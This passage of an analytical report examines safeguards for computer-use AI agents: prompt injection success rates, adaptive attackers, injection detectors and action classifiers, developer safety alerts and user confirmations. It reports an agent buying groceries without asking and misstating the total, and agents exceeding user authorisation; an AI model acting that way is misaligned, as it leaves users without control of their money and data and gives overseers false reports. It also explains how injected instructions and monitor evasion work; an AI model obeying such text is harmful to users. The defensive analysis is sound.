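| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 12.0% | 11.1% | 2.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 8.0% | 7.6% | 1.4% |

Anthropic's headline rate of about 1% is for Opus 4.5 with improved safeguards, including a better system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model) and a better injection detector. Without safeguards, the rate for Opus 4.5 was 8.0%. The older Sonnet 4 did better with the new safeguards than Opus 4.5 did without any, so training alone can't explain the 1%.

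Training probably helps explain why Opus 4.5 did better than the other models when all of them ran unprotected. But the models differ in other ways too, and Sonnet 4.5 was no more resistant than Sonnet 4. Anthropic used another Claude model to classify each attack as a success or failure, and warned that it sometimes counted failed attacks as successes. The true success rates may therefore be somewhat lower. Even so, Anthropic called a 1% rate a meaningful risk.

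A separate test of computer use gives a better idea of what the model could do by itself. Anthropic used an adaptive attacker built by Gray Swan, an AI security testing company, and gave it up to 200 attempts. In standard mode with no added safeguards, Opus 4.5 had an attack success rate of 28.6%, compared with 85.7% for Sonnet 4.5. No attack succeeded when Opus 4.5 used extended thinking, a mode in which it reasons longer before acting.

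This was a large improvement, but the percentages are consistent with only 14 test scenarios, with attackers succeeding against Opus 4.5 in four and Sonnet 4.5 in twelve. In response to the zero result, Anthropic planned to use stronger attackers. This was justified, since attacks from professional red-teamers in a later browser test succeeded 17.6% of the time against the unprotected Opus 4.5.

### Why new attacks still get through

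The model learns from examples, and an attacker can try something unlike any of them. The model should learn to check any request against the user's task, but it may instead learn to recognise the wording of the attacks it has seen.

Google DeepMind's results show that testing a model on old attacks can be misleading. Shi and colleagues took 1,799 prompts containing injections developed against Gemini 2.0. These had succeeded 92% of the time against that model, but succeeded only 18% of the time against the newly trained Gemini 2.5. The researchers then let their automated attackers adapt to the new model, and one attacker succeeded 94.6% of the time when trying to leak a passport number through a calendar event.

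The training data included attacks that misused the email function, but none that misused the calendar function. The same attacker's success rate through email fell from 99.8% on the old model to 53.6% on the new one, while through the calendar it fell only from 100% to 94.6%. This suggests that the model learned something specific to email. But the success rate of another attack method, which uses strings of random-looking text, fell from 98.6% to zero in the calendar scenario, so some of the training did carry over.

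Narrow training data may be part of the problem. He, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* that developers often build their examples from a few templates, and that even an automated attacker tends to repeat whichever trick works best. They tested seven defences on a small open model, one of them based on training. The highest success rate against each defence averaged 21.7% with fixed attacks and 41.8% with adaptive ones.

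That comparison probably exaggerates the benefit of adapting the attacks. The researchers tested the fixed attacks on 420 cases but the adaptive ones on only 40, which they had chosen because those cases were vulnerable. Still, the trained defence was one of several that looked strong against fixed attacks but did much worse against adaptive ones.

He and colleagues propose two changes to the training. They reward the attacker for using strategies that are rare in the existing data, and they train the defending model to reason at each step about whether its next action follows from the user's task. Checking actions against the task seems sensible, because the user's request stays the same however the attacker rewords the injection. In their tests, each of the six adaptive attacks succeeded less than 10% of the time. But they tested small models using tools through text, so the result may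 not hold for an agent that works from screenshots.

Training against an attacker that keeps learning doesn't remove the problem either. In *AdvSim2Real*, Hashmi, Ranjan and colleagues (2026) trained a small web agent on simulated pages while its tasks and attacker changed along with it. In tests against a stronger model that wasn't used in training, the agent completed 30.7% of its tasks under attack, up from 23.0% before training.

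The agent also completed about 6 percentage points more tasks when nobody attacked it, so some of the improvement may reflect greater general competence. The study counted any unfinished user task as a failure, even if the agent had only become confused and stopped, so the attacker did not get what they wanted in all of the remaining 69% of cases.

OpenAI's larger effort leaves a similar uncertainty. Wallace reports that GPT-Red reliably breaks the company's models up to GPT-5.5 and finds more successful attacks than human red-teamers. OpenAI trained GPT-5.6 against GPT-Red, so a good result against GPT-Red is weaker evidence of how the model would handle attackers with different methods. OpenAI says prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'".

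Training is still useful when combined with another safeguard. Shi and colleagues added a warning to Gemini's prompt not to reveal private information, and tested it against the same kind of attack that had reached a 94.6% success rate in the calendar scenario. With the warning, the success rate was 10.8% on the older model and 6.2% on the trained one. The drawback of such a strict warning is that users sometimes want an agent to share private information, such as a passport number needed to book a flight.

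## Detectors that look for injected instructions

Even a well-trained agent obeys some injections, so developers also use detectors, which flag suspected attacks in the material the agent reads. Some detectors are classifiers, separate models that sort content into suspicious and harmless. Others are probes, which read the internal state of the agent's own model. A detector only has to spot attacks, whereas the agent has to resist them while carrying out the user's task. Developers can also update a detector much faster than they can retrain an agent.

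### Operator's prompt injection monitor

OpenAI calls Operator's detector the prompt injection monitor. It checks what is on the agent's screen, in four steps:

1. Operator opens a page or an email, and the contents appear on its screen.
2. The monitor checks the screen for anything that looks like an injection.
3. If it finds something, it pauses Operator so that the agent takes no further action.
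4. Operator shows the user a warning.

The pause doesn't require the agent to notice anything wrong, which is useful because an agent that has mistaken an injection for a genuine request has no reason to report it. But if the monitor misses an injection, the text stays in the agent's context and may affect a later action, when the screen itself looks harmless.

OpenAI tested the monitor on 77 injection attempts from red-teaming sessions and reported 99% recall and 90% precision. The monitor missed one attempt, which OpenAI called borderline and which did not work on Operator. A precision of 90% implies about eight false alarms in the same test, but OpenAI does not describe the harmless examples that caused them. In a separate check on 13,704 harmless screens from normal use, the monitor flagged 46, or 0.34%.

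OpenAI tuned the monitor for high recall. A detector typically gives each screen a score, and the developer chooses the score that triggers an alarm. A lower threshold catches more attacks but interrupts more harmless work. Favouring recall makes sense for an agent with access to someone's email, since a false alarm briefly interrupts the user, while a missed attack could expose private messages.

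The 99% recall figure is uncertain because it is based on only 77 attempts, of which the detector caught 76. Even if those attempts were a random sample of attacks, the true recall could be as low as about 94%, at the 95% confidence level. They were not a random sample, because they came from attacks that OpenAI already knew about.

The monitor did worse on unfamiliar attacks. After one red-teaming session found new attacks, OpenAI raised the monitor's recall from 79% to 99% in a day. Those percentages match 61 and 76 out of 77, so OpenAI may have used the same set of attempts for both measurements. If that set also included older attacks that the monitor already caught, the monitor's recall on the new attacks alone was below 79% before the update.

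The quick improvement shows that OpenAI could respond to a known attack without waiting to retrain Operator. It is unclear how well the updated monitor would handle a new attack, because OpenAI does not say whether it tested the monitor on any attempts left out of the update. For attacks not yet reported, 79% is probably the better guide, and even that may be optimistic.

An attacker can also try to fool the monitor. OpenAI acknowledges that many of Operator's safeguards rely on machine learning, and that making such systems resist deliberate attacks is an unsolved research problem. The monitor still makes the attacker's job harder, because the same page has to get the agent to follow its instructions without the monitor flagging it.

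OpenAI published much less about the detectors in its next product, ChatGPT agent. The product had "multiple automated monitors and filters", which OpenAI said it could update rapidly, but the system card gives no recall, precision or false-alarm rate for them. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the newer detectors were better than Operator's.

### How often an alarm is correct

The monitor's precision would fall below 90% in everyday browsing, because injections are much rarer there than in a red-teaming set. OpenAI did not publish what share of the screens Operator sees contain injections, so any estimate of precision in use has to assume that share.

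If 1 screen in 10,000 contains an injection, a million screens include 100 hostile ones and 999,900 harmless ones. With 99% recall, the monitor catches 99 of the hostile screens, but it also flags 0.34% of the harmless ones, or about 3,400 screens. The user therefore sees roughly 34 false alarms for every real one.

The result depends heavily on the assumed share of hostile screens:

| Share of hostile screens | Correct alarms per million screens | False alarms per million screens | Precision |
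|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 9,900 | 3,320 | 75% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 990 | 3,350 | 23% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 99 | 3,360 | 3% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 10 | 3,360 | 0.3% |

The monitor would reach 90% precision in use only if about 3% of all screens were hostile. Someone who browses mainly well-known sites presumably sees far fewer hostile screens.

An alarm with 3% precision is still informative. In the 1-in-10,000 case, a flagged screen is almost 300 times as likely to be hostile as a random screen. Of the roughly 996,500 screens that raise no alarm, only one is hostile. But Operator stops work at every alarm, including the 97% that are false.

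If screens were independent, a task that takes 50 screens would have about a 15% chance of at least one false pause. But an agent often sees the same page several times in a row as it scrolls and fills in fields, and a harmless page that triggers the monitor once will probably trigger it again. At the same average rate, false alarms would therefore affect fewer tasks but interrupt each of those tasks more often.

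Some users would also see more false alarms than others. Someone who asks an agent to summarise articles about prompt injection, for example, might trigger the monitor repeatedly, because such articles tend to quote the kind of text it flags. Users who find that almost every warning is false may start dismissing warnings without reading them, and the monitor's high recall then won't help much against a real attack.

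### What happens after an alarm

Pausing the agent is only one possible response to an alarm. Developers have used at least four:

- Operator pauses and warns the user.
- Claude in Chrome adds a warning for the model, telling it to treat the content with suspicion.
- An earlier version of Anthropic's tool for developers made Claude ask the user for confirmation before its next action.
- Claude in Chrome can block an action outright if a second detector finds that it doesn't match the user's request.

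The number of false alarms a developer can accept depends on what happens when the detector flags something. If the detector only warns the model, a false alarm barely affects the user, because the model can recheck the page and continue. The developer can therefore set a low threshold and catch more attacks. But the warning works only if the model acts on it, and the attacker is trying to mislead that same model.

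A pause gives stronger protection as long as the user is present and makes a good decision. It works poorly for overnight tasks, because a harmless page may leave the agent idle until morning. Blocking an action works without a user, but a false alarm can leave the task unfinished or send the agent looking for another way to complete it.

When Anthropic upgraded its Chrome safeguards in November 2025, it improved both the classifiers and the way it guides Claude after they flag something. The classifiers covered hidden text, manipulated images and deceptive elements in a page's interface. Improving only the classifiers might have achieved little if Claude ignored what they flagged.

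### Safety alerts for developers

OpenAI and Anthropic also let other companies build computer-use agents on their models. When a detector flags a possible injection in one of these agents, what happens next may depend on code that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic wrote.

Microsoft, which sells access to OpenAI's models through its Azure cloud service, has described how OpenAI's alerts work. Microsoft's *Computer Use (preview) in Azure OpenAI* lists three checks:

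- Malicious instructions: the service examines the screenshot for content that might change the model's behaviour.
- Irrelevant domain: the service looks at the address of the current site and judges whether the site is relevant to the conversation so far.
- Sensitive domain: the service looks at the same address and warns if the site is a sensitive one.

Both address checks work only if the developer's program sends the address with the screenshot, which is optional. They can catch some attacks that the screenshot check misses. For example, if an injection on a recipe page sends the agent to an unrelated file-sharing site, the destination may look suspicious.

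When a check is triggered, the service attaches an alert to the model's next requested action. In Microsoft's example, the developer's program receives a proposed mouse click with a warning about malicious instructions. To continue, the program must return the alert, marked as acknowledged, in its next request.

Microsoft tells developers to show every alert to the end user, who should confirm that the agent is behaving as intended. Its sample program prints the warning and asks whether to proceed. It performs the click only if the person types "y", and otherwise ends the task.

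The developer's program must ask before it clicks, because it controls the mouse, not OpenAI's service. A badly written program could click first and deal with the alert afterwards, when the email might already have been sent and the service could only refuse the next request.

An acknowledgement also doesn't prove that anyone has read the warning. In a 2025 post on OpenAI's developer forum, *Computer tool has unacknowledged safety check*, a developer described an agent that kept failing with an error about an unacknowledged alert, usually when it had to click on an icon. The developer asked how to prevent the error or make the agent ignore it and continue. That is understandable if the alerts were false, but a program set to ignore them would also ignore real ones.

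*Drive a browser with OpenAI Computer Use*, a guide from Steel, which provides browsers that agents can control, includes a starter program that acknowledges every alert automatically. Steel advises developers to change this setting before using the program in production and to have a person approve each alert. If a developer forgets, the detector will still work, but nobody will see its alerts.

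OpenAI has deprecated the preview tool that Microsoft's page describes, but its technical reference for developers, *Input Items*, still includes alerts and acknowledgements. The sample program in OpenAI's current guide now has a safer default and stops when an alert arrives. The guide advises developers to add human approval only if their application can handle it. If a developer forgets to add approval, the task stops instead of continuing unchecked.

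However, developers who follow OpenAI's recommended setup for GPT-6 Astra may not receive these alerts. In that setup, the model uses ordinary function calls to send short scripts for the developer's program to run, instead of requesting individual clicks. OpenAI lists a field for safety alerts on computer calls, which request clicks and keystrokes, but none on function calls. OpenAI may run other checks on these agents that developers can't see.

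This leaves more of the work to the developer, particularly because a single script can perform many actions. OpenAI tells developers to enforce permissions in the environment where the script runs. It also provides prompt text that tells the agent to stop if it sees a likely injection, tell the user what looks suspicious and ask how to proceed. The text is easy to add, but it relies on the agent to spot injections, so it fails whenever the agent mistakes one for a genuine instruction.

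Anthropic says its system for developers uses classifiers to automatically scan whatever the computer-use tools return, including screenshots. If the classifiers flag a possible injection, they steer Claude to check whether the instruction really came from the user before acting on it. This protects developers who write no code to handle flagged injections, and it requires no acknowledgement that a carelessly written program could give automatically.

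In 2025, Anthropic described a stricter response, in which a flagged screenshot made Claude ask the user for confirmation before the next action. The current wording seems to let Claude judge the suspicious text itself, for instance by comparing it with the user's original request. If Claude does so, users will answer fewer needless questions, but Claude will have more chances to misjudge the text.

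Developers can ask Anthropic to turn the classifiers off, because the extra protection may not suit agents that work with no human present to answer a question. Those agents also have nobody to notice a successful attack, so Anthropic's advice to isolate Claude from sensitive data and actions matters most for them.

### Probes and action checks in Claude in Chrome

For the general release of Claude in Chrome in 2026, Anthropic combined a check on what Claude reads with a check on what it does. Anthropic's earlier example of a vendor's email with instructions for Claude to forward confidential messages shows how the two should work together.

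1. Claude opens the email, and the extension returns its contents.
2. Probes scan the contents before Claude acts on them. If they detect a likely attack, Claude receives a warning to be suspicious and, if necessary, to check with the user.
3. Claude chooses its next action. If the probes missed the injection, or Claude disregarded the warning, it may try to forward the messages.
4. A classifier compares the proposed action with the user's original request. The user asked for drafts and said nothing about forwarding, so the classifier should block the action.

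The action classifier doesn't have to detect the injection. He and colleagues trained a model to check its own actions against the task in much the same way, but a separate classifier can still flag an action after the agent has gone wrong.

This classifier would have difficulty catching some attacks. For example, the "mailbox hygiene" email from the 2025 pilot requested an action that could pass as part of the user's task. The classifier also does little about an injection that only changes Claude's advice, such as hidden text that makes it recommend the wrong apartment, because the user asked for a recommendation.

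The classifier may be open to attack too. Anthropic's *Use Claude in Chrome safely*, a help page for users, explains that this automatic check can see the latest screenshot. The screenshot helps the classifier determine what a click would do, but it may also contain the attacker's text.

Anthropic now relies on this classifier for decisions that users previously made themselves. Claude automatically approves actions it judges safe. When the check finds a risk, it either blocks the action or pauses for the user's approval. Users can switch to manual approval to review each action. In Claude's side panel in the browser, automatic approval is the default on plans where the panel runs as a session of Cowork, Anthropic's agent for longer tasks.

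Anthropic tested the detectors with attacks from professional red-teamers and counted the attacks that reached the model. Against Claude Opus 4.5, these attacks succeeded 17.6% of the time without additional safeguards and 16.7% of the time with the strongest safeguards available in November 2025, which included probes. The safeguards therefore stopped only about one in twenty of the attacks that would otherwise have worked.

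This effect is surprisingly small. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that its improved safeguards cut the success rate of attacks against the same model from 8.0% to 1.4%. Among other differences between the two tests, Anthropic ran the newer one with extended thinking and graded it with a more capable system.

Differences in the attacks probably explain most of the gap. The November test used known techniques, so the detectors may well have been trained on similar examples. The professional red-teamers supplied stronger attacks, which the probes at the time mostly failed to stop.

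Newer models did much better on the same test. Without additional safeguards, attacks succeeded 3.8% of the time against Opus 5, less than a quarter of the rate for Opus 4.5. With both probes and the action classifier, no attacks succeeded against Opus 5, Sonnet 5 or Mythos 5. The rate for Fable 5 was 0.3%, and Anthropic confirmed by hand that all the successful attacks involved low-severity scenarios.

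The detectors evidently stopped the attacks that still worked on Opus 5, but Anthropic does not report how much the probes and the classifier each contributed. The weak result for Opus 4.5 suggests that the classifier may have stopped most of these attacks. However, since November 2025 Anthropic has improved its training of the probes and widened the range of attacks they cover, so the probes could be much better now.

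It's also unclear how close to zero the true rates are, because Anthropic did not publish the number of attacks. If Fable 5 failed at least twice, its 0.3% rate implies roughly 600 or more attacks reached it. With 600 attacks on Opus 5, zero successes would be compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.5%.

Anthropic moved to this test because its original one had become too easy. When it ran the older attacks in Cowork, none succeeded against Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5, even with the probes and classifiers switched off, so the original test couldn't measure what the detectors add.

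Anthropic's announcement gives no false-alarm rate for either detector, which makes the attack success rates of zero harder to judge. A classifier that blocked every action would also reduce the attack success rate to zero, but it would make the extension useless. Without a figure like OpenAI's 46 alarms in 13,704 screens, outsiders can't tell how much legitimate work the new checks interrupt.

Anthropic still asks users to watch for attacks that the detectors miss. It warns that the risk "is not zero" and that a successful new attack could expose private data. It advises users to stop a task if Claude suddenly discusses unrelated topics, opens unexpected websites or asks for sensitive information. This advice helps users who are watching the browser, but automatic approval makes it easier to look away.

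### Google's layered checks

Google described a similar combination for its Gemini agent in November 2026. According to Google's *How Gemini’s defense-in-depth approach works*, classifiers scan search results, web pages, emails and files before this content reaches the planner, the part of the system that decides what to do next. Further checks look for signs of injection as Gemini reads the material.

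A separate Action Safety Agent reviews actions that would change something on a website or in a connected tool. It compares the user's original request, the steps taken so far and the exact details of the proposed action. Reviewing the earlier steps could help against gradual attacks, in which each action seems reasonable by itself. If an action has real-world consequences, the Action Safety Agent pauses and asks the user to confirm, even if the user has chosen "Always allow" for that site or tool.

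Google uses another system, Policy Guardian, to check the commands and scripts that Gemini runs. Simple rules quickly allow routine operations, and a language model evaluates ambiguous or risky ones against the user's request and the session history. Policy Guardian can block a command or refer it to the user. It can also send feedback so that Gemini tries a safer approach, in which case a false alarm delays the task but doesn't necessarily end it.

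Google did not publish success rates or false-alarm rates with this description, so its detectors can't be compared with Anthropic's or OpenAI's. Google also added fixed rules on which web addresses Gemini can open or send information to, "because no detector catches every injection attempt". These rules can stop a leak even when every classifier labels the page harmless.

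## Confirmation before purchases, messages and deletions

Even without an attack, an agent can do harm by misreading the screen or misunderstanding the user. The main safeguard against such mistakes is to have the agent ask the user to confirm before it acts.

### Errors on everyday tasks

Before releasing Operator, OpenAI ran the model without safeguards on 100 prompts that resembled the tasks it expected from users, such as making purchases and managing email. OpenAI found 13 errors that caused some nuisance. A user could have reversed eight of them within a few minutes, but the other five were harder to undo or possibly severe:

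- Operator sent an email to the wrong recipient.
- It wrongly removed email labels in bulk, on two occasions.
- It set a reminder to take medication for the wrong date.
- It ordered the wrong item for food delivery.

This was an internal test of mistakes, not of attacks. The errors came from the model's own failures on ordinary requests.

With only 100 prompts, the true error rate could be from roughly 8% to 21%, at the 95% confidence level. For the five serious errors, the range is about 2% to 11%. These ranges assume the prompts were a random sample of what users ask for, but they were OpenAI's guess at how people would use a product it had not yet released. OpenAI says the model worked best on short, repeatable tasks and had trouble with calendars, so users with more complicated requests may have seen more errors.

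These rates are too high for an agent that acts unchecked. If Operator made five serious errors per 100 tasks, someone who gave it five tasks a day would see one about every four days.

### Where the pause falls

OpenAI applied its ranking by severity and reversibility both to the user's goal and to the individual actions that achieve it. Buying shoes is an acceptable goal, for example, but one of the actions involved needs approval:

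1. Operator searches for shoes. A bad search costs nothing.
2. It puts a pair in the cart and goes to the checkout. The user can still remove them.
3. It stops and asks the user whether to complete the purchase.
4. If the user agrees, it places the order.

Willison (2025) published part of Operator's system prompt, which the security researcher Johann Rehberger had obtained. The prompt tells the model to ask "before the final step of any task with external side effects", such as purchases, deletions, edits to data, appointments and messages. It tells the model not to ask before adding items to a cart. An agent that followed the prompt perfectly would have asked for approval before each of the five serious errors in OpenAI's test.

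When an agent asks for confirmation just before it acts, the user can approve a specific action. At checkout, the user can see the exact shoes, price and delivery address, whereas at the start the agent could only have asked whether to buy some shoes. In one of OpenAI's examples, Operator selects all the emails under a label and then asks whether to delete them.

A single pause late in a task may come long after the agent has made a mistake. In the interviews for *When Should Users Check?* (2025), people typically dealt with an agent's error by reviewing its history from the beginning, correcting the mistake and having the agent redo the work. They wanted some checks before the end, though fewer when the agent was accurate, and one participant would rather do a task alone than check every step. A single late pause therefore suits a short purchase better than a long task in which later steps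 depend on earlier ones.

OpenAI has since given developers a more detailed policy. OpenAI recommends three levels of user involvement:

| Level | What happens | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-off | The user takes over from the agent | The final step of changing a password; getting past a browser's security warning |
| Always confirm | The agent asks immediately before acting | Deleting data; sending a message; confirming a financial transaction |
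| Pre-approval | The agent may proceed if the original request explicitly allowed the action | Logging in to a site the user asked to visit; uploading, moving or renaming files |

Deletions need a fresh confirmation even when the user requested them. This makes sense because someone who asks the agent to delete old newsletters has approved the goal but hasn't seen which emails the agent selected. Operator's prompt also required the agent to ask before moving files, but the newer policy lets the user approve moves in advance.

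The guide recommends that each question explain the action and its risk. An agent may combine several well-defined actions it is about to take into one question, which reduces interruptions, but it shouldn't ask for approval of later steps that are still unclear.

In OpenAI's own products, confirmation depends heavily on the model. OpenAI trained ChatGPT agent to ask before finalizing actions that affect the world, so the agent has to identify when its next click is such an action. If it misidentifies an order button as a way to see the total price, it may not ask. OpenAI's latest guidance tells developers to put controls in their own software as well as in the model's instructions. For instance, a payment tool that requires the user's approval would still request it if the model did not.

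### How often the agents ask

OpenAI tested Operator's confirmations on 607 tasks in 20 categories of risky action. The agent had an average recall of 92%. If every task counted equally, it failed to ask in about 49 of them. OpenAI repeated the test on the o3 version and later published a similar measure for ChatGPT agent:

| Agent | Recall reported at release | Recall given in July 2025 | Recall on financial transactions |
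|---|---|---|---|
| Operator, January 2025 | 92% | 90.8% | Not published |
| Operator, o3 version, May 2025 | 94% | 92.1% | 100% |
| ChatGPT agent, July 2025 | 91.0% | 91.0% | 100% |

When OpenAI released ChatGPT agent in July, it gave slightly lower figures for both versions of Operator than it had originally reported. It did not explain the difference, but may have changed the test or the grading. The July figures are probably the fairest comparison, and they show little change in overall recall over six months.

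OpenAI says 91.0% underestimates how often ChatGPT agent asks for confirmation, because many of the apparent failures were "false negatives", presumably cases where the agent behaved correctly but the test marked it as failing. OpenAI doesn't say how many there were, or whether they also affected Operator's scores.

ChatGPT agent's results on three kinds of critical action are more reassuring. It asked for confirmation before 100% of financial transactions, 100% of changes to permissions (on cloud documents, for example) and 99.9% of high-stakes messages. A missed confirmation for one of these could do far more damage than one for a routine edit, so OpenAI was right to report them separately, though it did not do so for deletions.

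OpenAI did not publish the number of attempts behind these percentages. The test of high-stakes messages must have included at least 667 attempts to score 99.9%, because a single failure in fewer would round to 99.8% or lower. A score of 100% could come from a test of any size. If financial transactions were an average-sized category in the test of the o3 version, there were only about 30 of them, and a perfect score on 30 tasks is compatible with a true recall as low as about 90%.

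With a recall of 92%, an agent fails to ask for confirmation before 8% of the actions that require it. If these misses were independent, an agent that took ten such actions would have a 57% chance of skipping at least one confirmation. Most skipped confirmations would do no harm, because the agent usually gets the action right.

OpenAI published no figure for how often Operator asked for confirmation unnecessarily. Willison described the demonstration version as "understandably cautious" and said it asked for confirmation frequently. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), which tested agents on manipulative web pages, found that Operator avoided the manipulation more often than the other agents and asked for confirmation in sensitive situations.

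### An unapproved grocery order

About two weeks after launch, Operator bought groceries without asking. Washington Post columnist Geoffrey Fowler described the purchase in *I let ChatGPT’s new ‘agent’ manage my life* (2025).

Fowler asked Operator to find the cheapest dozen eggs he could have delivered. He gave it his address and logged in to grocery services, which gave it access to his saved credit cards. Operator found eggs for $5.99 on a site with a $20 minimum order. Fowler told it that it could add more eggs to check the final price. Operator switched to Instacart instead, and Fowler walked away from his computer.

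A few minutes later, his credit card app alerted him to a purchase. Operator had bought a dozen eggs for $13.19, and charges for delivery, service, priority handling, a bag and a tip brought the total to $31.43. Operator reported the order afterwards but gave the total as $19.68.

OpenAI acknowledged that Operator had made a mistake and fallen short of its safeguards. It said it was examining why the agent "occasionally doesn't send confirmations". It had begun adding stricter confirmation requirements and better detection of ambiguous situations where the agent should ask the user.

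A single purchase can't show how often this happened, but OpenAI's word "occasionally" is consistent with a recall of 92%. Three months later, the o3 version scored perfectly on financial transactions. The stricter requirements may have helped, although OpenAI didn't attribute the score to them.

In this incident, Operator bought something when the user had asked only for a price, and it did not ask for confirmation first. A misunderstanding about which step it was taking would explain both errors. Confirmations may therefore be less reliable when the agent is confused, which is when the user needs them most. An average over tasks that the agent mostly understands would not reveal this.

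Operator placed the order without showing Fowler a confirmation prompt, so careful reading could not have stopped it. OpenAI's watch mode, which pauses the agent on sensitive sites when the user leaves, evidently did not apply to Instacart.

### What the 90% claim assumes

OpenAI says confirmations reduced the risk from model mistakes by about 90%. It doesn't show how it calculated this, but the figure is close to the 92% recall. The two figures would match if users caught nearly every mistake the agent asked them about.

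A confirmation prevents harm only if the agent asks and the user notices the error. With 92% recall, users would have to catch about 98% of the errors they were shown to reduce the risk by 90%. If they caught half, the risk would fall by only 46%. From a starting rate of five serious errors per 100 tasks, a 90% reduction would leave 0.5 per 100, and a 46% reduction would leave 2.7. These estimates assume that the agent is as likely to ask when it has made a mistake as when it hasn't, and the egg purchase gives some reason to doubt that.

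A user asked to confirm an action can spot a wrong email address or medication date if the request includes it. A request to change hundreds of emails at once is harder to check, because the user would have to look through the selection to find one that doesn't belong.

The agent's description may also be wrong. When Fowler asked Operator to find a cheaper internet plan, it reported one for $13 a month. The plan actually cost $13 less than his current one, and Operator had missed the minus sign. He found the mistake by looking at the browser window. A request to approve the switch would have contained the same error. Users therefore need to check the page itself, at least when money is involved.

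### Approval by habit

People who face many permission requests may stop reading them. The best figures come from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which traditionally asked for permission before running commands or changing files. Anthropic reported in *How we built Claude Code auto mode* that users accepted 93% of these requests, and in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) that the figure was 97% by August 2026.

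Most commands are probably safe and deserve approval, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless. To find out whether people notice dangerous commands, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research company. Partway through each coding session, it replaced one ordinary request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it came after 50 or more requests.

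The testers were working in a test environment, so they had less reason to be careful than someone protecting their own files. But they knew that someone was evaluating them, although not on what. Low stakes are a weaker explanation for the decline over a session, because the stakes were the same throughout. The decline suggests that repeated requests themselves make people less attentive.

If people noticed Operator's errors as rarely as these testers noticed dangerous commands, confirmations would prevent only about 13% of the harm instead of 90%. That estimate is probably too pessimistic for purchases, because Operator asks in plain language and only before consequential steps, while a coding agent may show dozens of technical commands in a day. Claude Code's users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude presented for approval, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. They were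 evidently reading the plans, though they may have rejected many of them for reasons unrelated to safety.

Other research supports the distinction between reading a request and understanding it. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105. In 80 cases, users had let the agent act without asking, often to avoid hundreds of requests. In 31, the request was uninformative. For example, it might show a script's name but not what the script would do. A browser agent can make the same mistake by asking whether to "continue" without saying that this will place an order.

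The software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described becoming less careful over time, clicking through familiar requests and sometimes skipping review under time pressure. Their approvals did not necessarily mean they trusted the agent more. A system that uses past approvals to decide what to allow in future could therefore treat approvals given out of fatigue as permission.

Anthropic found that 62% of Claude Code users had either bypassed permission checks or told Claude not to ask again about shell commands, and that a quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks off. But users who approve fewer actions may still supervise in other ways. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* reports that experienced users let the agent work longer without approving each step, but interrupt it more often.

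### Claude's move to automatic approval

Claude for Chrome began with confirmations much like Operator's for actions such as publishing, purchasing and sharing personal data. Anthropic's *Piloting Claude for Chrome* also describes permissions for individual websites, which users could grant or revoke at any time. Even the autonomous mode kept some safeguards for highly sensitive actions.

Anthropic added automatic approval with the general release in 2026. Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome permissions guide* describes three modes:

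- With manual approval, Claude asks before each action. In the older side panel, it instead presents a plan and, once the user approves it, asks again only before sensitive actions or departures from the plan.
- With automatic approval, the action classifier reviews each step in place of the user. If it keeps blocking Claude, Claude returns to asking the user about each step.
- With approvals skipped, Claude doesn't pause and nothing checks its actions automatically.

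Asking before every action, including the intermediate steps that Operator took without asking, gives the user more chances to catch an error. It also produces many more routine questions, and Anthropic's testers became less attentive when faced with those. The older panel's plan uses the user's attention better, if it is specific enough to reveal a mistake.

Purchases, messages and deletions now receive different treatment:

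| Action | Operator, 2025 | Claude for Chrome pilot, default mode | Claude in Chrome, automatic approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Making a purchase | Asks first | Asks first | Anthropic prohibits it |
| Sending a message | Asks first | Asks before publishing; Anthropic doesn't mention private messages | May proceed if the check finds it safe |
| Deleting something | Asks first | Anthropic doesn't mention it | Anthropic prohibits permanent deletion |
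| Entering sensitive data | Usually asks before submitting a form | Asks before sharing personal data | Asks first |

The biggest change is for messages. The agent can send an email without asking the user to confirm it if the classifier labels it as matching the user's request. This saves time when the user has already dictated the message, but the classifier may miss a wrong recipient if the request was vague.

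The ban on purchases would prevent an unwanted grocery order if Claude always obeyed it. However, Anthropic's help pages are not entirely consistent. On one page, Anthropic prohibits purchases but tells users to stay close when a task involves money. On another, it says users remain responsible for any purchases Claude makes. Anthropic also says in one place that Claude may enter sensitive data with permission, and in another that Claude must not enter it at all.

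Anthropic's main evidence for automatic approval comes from Claude Code, where it released the feature as a preview in March 2026 and made it the default for several plans in August. The automatic check blocked 89% of the dangerous commands that Anthropic had shown to the 1,053 testers, who blocked 13.6%. It blocked 800 commands that a tester had approved, while testers blocked only six that it had allowed.

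Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. Of those with manual approval, 6.3% contained a serious harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those with automatic approval. This comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment because users chose their own mode and may have used manual approval for riskier work. The flagged sessions were also not a random sample, and Anthropic had a model grade them.

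These results are a good reason to prefer automatic approval to hurried manual approval, but not to careful review. In an earlier test on 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what the user authorised, the classifier missed 17%. Anthropic said it was not a replacement for careful human review of high-stakes infrastructure.

The results may also not fully apply to a browser. Claude in Chrome uses the same mechanism, but developers can often undo a bad edit using the project's history, while users cannot reliably recall a sent email. Anthropic's published tests of the extension measured attacks, not Claude's own mistakes, such as choosing the wrong recipient.

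In October 2026, Anthropic announced that automatic approval would become the default for new sessions in most Claude apps on its Pro, Max and Team plans. It still advises Chrome users to review what Claude does, or consider switching back to manual approval, when a task involves money, messages sent in their name or important files.

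## Watch mode, refused tasks and blocked sites

A confirmation covers a single action, and an agent may have read the user's whole inbox before it asks for one. OpenAI and Anthropic therefore also set rules for entire sites and tasks. The mildest rule requires the user to supervise the agent on sensitive sites. A stricter rule has the agent refuse certain types of task, and the strictest blocks it from certain sites.

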